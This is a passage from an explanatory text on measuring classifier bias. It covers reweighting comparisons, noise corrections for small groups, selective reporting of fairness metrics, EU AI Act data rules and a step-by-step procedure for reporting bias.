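| What differs between the groups | Example | Model without group membership | Best possible model with group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features (covariate shift) | One group has less steady incomes, but people with the same income repay equally often | Features; scores also work if the model is the best possible | Features or scores |
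| Outcomes of people with the same features (outcome shift) | Incomes are alike, but one group has fewer savings, which the data do not record | None of the three | Scores |
| Base rates (label shift) | A disease is more common in one group but looks the same on X-rays | True labels | Scores |
| Features of people in the same class (presentation shift) | The disease is equally common in both groups but looks different on X-rays | None of the three | Scores |

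Scores appear throughout the last column because the best possible model that uses group membership is calibrated for every group. Any gap that remains in the ordinary results arises because one group has more people whose outcomes are hard to predict, such as those with scores near 0.5.

In real data, groups often differ both in their features and in how those features relate to the outcome. Holding features or true labels equal across groups is then generally not enough.

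### Comparing a group with similar people

To control for a difference, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population so that it resembles the group in some respect V, which can be features, true labels or scores. They then calculate

T = group's performance − reweighted population's performance.

Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with the same value of V belongs to the group. The researchers estimate this probability with a second model. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, this method avoids the extreme weights that can arise from dividing by a small probability.

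In the loan example, suppose there are 800 people in group A and 200 in group B. Group B includes 80 of the 720 people with steady incomes and 120 of the 280 with irregular incomes. The weights are therefore 80/720 = 0.11 and 120/280 = 0.43. After reweighting, 40% of the population has a steady income, as in group B.

The table compares three classifiers. All three are right for 95% of people with steady incomes.

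| Accuracy for people with irregular incomes, A / B | Group B's accuracy | Population's accuracy | Reweighted population's accuracy | T for group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 74.0% | 85.2% | 74.0% | 0 |
| 60% / 50% | 68.0% | 84.0% | 71.4% | −3.4 points |
| 45% / 45% | 65.0% | 81.0% | 65.0% | 0 |

For the first classifier, the difference in income fully explains why group B's accuracy is 11.2 points below the population's. For the second, income explains most of the gap but leaves 3.4 points unexplained. The classifier could be treating group B differently, or irregular incomes could be associated with more defaults in group B. The 3.4 points also understate the gap between the groups, because the population includes group B. Reweighting only group A would give a gap of 6 points.

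Pfohl and colleagues warn that a poorly fitted model can pass, and the third classifier is an example. It is less accurate than the best possible predictor by 9 points for group B and 3 points for group A, perhaps because its developers had too few training examples of people with irregular incomes. T is still zero because the classifier performs equally badly for everyone with an irregular income, whichever group they belong to. Comparing people with equal scores has a similar weakness, since a badly fitted model can still satisfy sufficiency.

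T is also uninformative if the features predict a person's group almost perfectly. Nearly everyone who gets substantial weight then belongs to the group, so the comparison is between the group and itself.

The gap may be unjust even when T is zero for a well-fitted model. If employers give one group less regular work because of discrimination, controlling for income removes the effect of that discrimination from the result. Pfohl and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where accurate prediction serves the fairness goal, and say that evaluators should not assume that it does.

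### Income and public health coverage

Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on Californian census records from 2013 to 2018. One task was to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000 a year, using 950,197 records. The other was to predict whether someone had public health insurance, using 729,432 records of people aged 65 or younger who earned less than $30,000.

Base rates differed widely among the six racial and ethnic groups. The share of high earners ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people, and the share with public insurance ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people. For each task, the researchers trained models with and without information about race and ethnicity.

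Including racial or ethnic group membership improved income predictions only slightly, but it improved insurance predictions for nearly every group. Differences in the other features explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance, where they generally did not explain the gaps. People with similar records but different racial or ethnic backgrounds evidently had different chances of being insured. When the insurance model did not use group membership, the same score also corresponded to different rates of insurance in different groups.

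The smallest group, which combined Native American, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander people, made up 0.9% of the income records. The income model's scores were still off for this group when the researchers added race and ethnicity as a feature, but not when they trained a separate model for each group. The researchers suggest that the group may have been too small to influence the shared model.

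The researchers recommend reporting both ordinary and controlled results. Neither is reliable if a person's chance of being in the dataset depended on both their group and their outcome. In one of the researchers' simulations, the data include 80% of each group's negatives, but 50% of one group's positives and 25% of the other's. Among people whose true risk is 50%, the share of positives in the data is then 38% for the first group and 24% for the second. A model that learns these figures will underestimate risk in both groups, more so in the second, and its predictions will look accurate on a test set collected in the same way.

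### Noise in small groups

Balancing a test set does not make up for having too few people in a group. In the screening example, the TPR gap between women and men is −0.10, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.18. Subsampling to 30 qualified applicants of each sex raises the margin to 0.22. Oversampling the women to 120 leaves it at 0.18, but an evaluator who counted the repeated women as new people would wrongly report 0.11.

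Noise is a bigger problem when a single number summarises many groups. The highest measured rate is often too high by chance and the lowest too low, so the gap between them includes both errors. If a classifier is right 80% of the time in every group and each group has 50 people, the average measured gap between the best and worst groups is about 13 points with five groups and 21 points with twenty. A classifier could therefore look more biased by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands.

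The variance across groups is easier to correct. Lum and colleagues subtract the average sampling variance from the measured variance and set negative results to zero. William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954 for a different purpose. For a group with a measured rate of Y and n relevant examples, the sampling variance is Y(1 − Y)/n. In this invented example, the rate is TPR, so n is the number of positives in the group.

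| Group | Positives | TPR | 95% confidence interval | Sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.80 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.0004 |
| B | 200 | 0.78 | 0.72–0.83 | 0.0009 |
| C | 100 | 0.82 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.0015 |
| D | 50 | 0.72 | 0.58–0.83 | 0.0040 |
| E | 25 | 0.88 | 0.70–0.96 | 0.0042 |

The largest gap is 16 points, between the two smallest groups. Subtracting the average sampling variance (0.0022) from the observed variance across the five TPRs (0.0034) leaves 0.0012, which reduces the estimated standard deviation across groups from 5.8 points to 3.5. All five confidence intervals include 0.80, so the data are also compatible with no difference between the groups.

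A confidence interval for the variance needs a second correction. Evaluators often use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original data, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The original rates already contain noise, and each new draw adds about as much again. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract

2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n²

for each group, where Y is now the rate in the bootstrap sample. At group D's measured rate, this is 0.0080, almost twice the original 0.0040.

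They tested the intervals on simulated data with 100 groups of 50 people. A 95% interval should include the true variance about 95% of the time.

| Share of intervals that include the true variance | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups have the same true rate | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| True rates range from 0.1 to 0.9 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

On Adult, a classifier's TPR differences by race and by age were no longer significant after both corrections. But the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people, and only some of them were high earners. That is too few to establish a difference in TPR or to rule out a serious one.

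Evaluators sometimes drop small groups to avoid this noise. Lum and colleagues object that this could further marginalise people who are already marginalised, since nobody would then check how the model treats them.

### Choosing a flattering result

An evaluator who can choose among several reasonable test sets and metrics can pick the combination that supports a preferred conclusion. The table shows the screening classifier's gaps on two versions of the same data.

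| Gap (women minus men) | As collected | Fully balanced |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Selection rate | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Precision | −0.11 | +0.08 |

A vendor could report equal accuracy on a balanced test set while a critic reports a 28-point gap in selection rate among real applicants. Both figures would be correct, and both sides could defend their choice of data.

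Results can also vary widely when the metric stays the same. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained 61,440 models to predict public health insurance and evaluated each in 28 ways. They always used the equalized odds difference between racial groups, which runs from 0 to 1, and varied three choices:

- whether to compare every racial group separately or only white people with everyone else;
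- whether to leave out of the test the groups that the developers had left out of training;
- which of seven populations to test, such as everyone, people in Los Angeles or only US citizens.

For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest results differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when Simson and colleagues compared all groups on the full test set, but a perfect 0 when they evaluated it another way. They call the deliberate use of such evaluation choices "fairness hacking".

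Tiny groups probably account for much of this range. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and a group with one positive can only have a TPR of 0 or 1. A score close to 1 may therefore be weak evidence about the model. The low scores can also mislead, because merging all the minority groups can hide bad results for one behind good results for another. The study covers only one prediction task, and its researchers strongly discourage some of the choices, such as leaving out groups.

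Simson and colleagues recommend publishing all the evaluation results, and warn against using the method to search for the best score. Running the evaluations takes little computation once a model is finished, because it doesn't have to be retrained. Evaluators could also commit to a main metric and test population before they see any results, which would make it harder to choose the ones that give a convenient result.

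### Testing data under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act favours representative data. Under the provision as amended in July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used, and reflect the intended setting, including its geography. Providers must examine the data for possible biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination.

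Article 10 doesn't prescribe a bias metric or require equal numbers from each group. It lets providers meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, which seems to allow a balanced test set alongside a representative one.

As of December 2026, these rules do not yet apply. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems of a type already on the market before the rules apply can generally stay there unless their design changes significantly.

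Evaluators can't compare racial groups without data on race. A new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If they keep the totals for each group and class, others can still recalculate many metrics later.

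### A procedure for reporting bias

The following steps use the screening classifier as an example.

1. Name the decision and the harm. The employer uses the label to decide whom to interview, and the main harm is rejecting a qualified applicant.
2. Choose a metric that measures this harm, preferably before seeing the results. Here it is the TPR gap. Precision could be a second metric, because interviewers lose time when the label is wrong.
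3. State the population. The test covers 300 people who applied to one employer. The report should say when they applied, who is missing and how someone decided which applicants were truly qualified.
4. Report the counts for each group and class. Here that means the true and false positives and negatives for each sex. Readers can use these eight counts to calculate the metrics for other base rates, assuming that the people within each class stay similar. With more than two classes, they need a table of true and predicted classes for each group.
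5. Show results on more than one mix. The precision gap changes direction between the actual applicants and fully balanced data, so the report should give both figures. If women and men differ in a relevant feature, such as how conventional their careers are, it should also compare applicants with similar careers.
6. Give the uncertainty. The TPR gap is −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to +0.08, so this test can't establish whether the classifier overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men. The same gap would be just large enough to rule out zero with about 150 qualified applicants of each sex.
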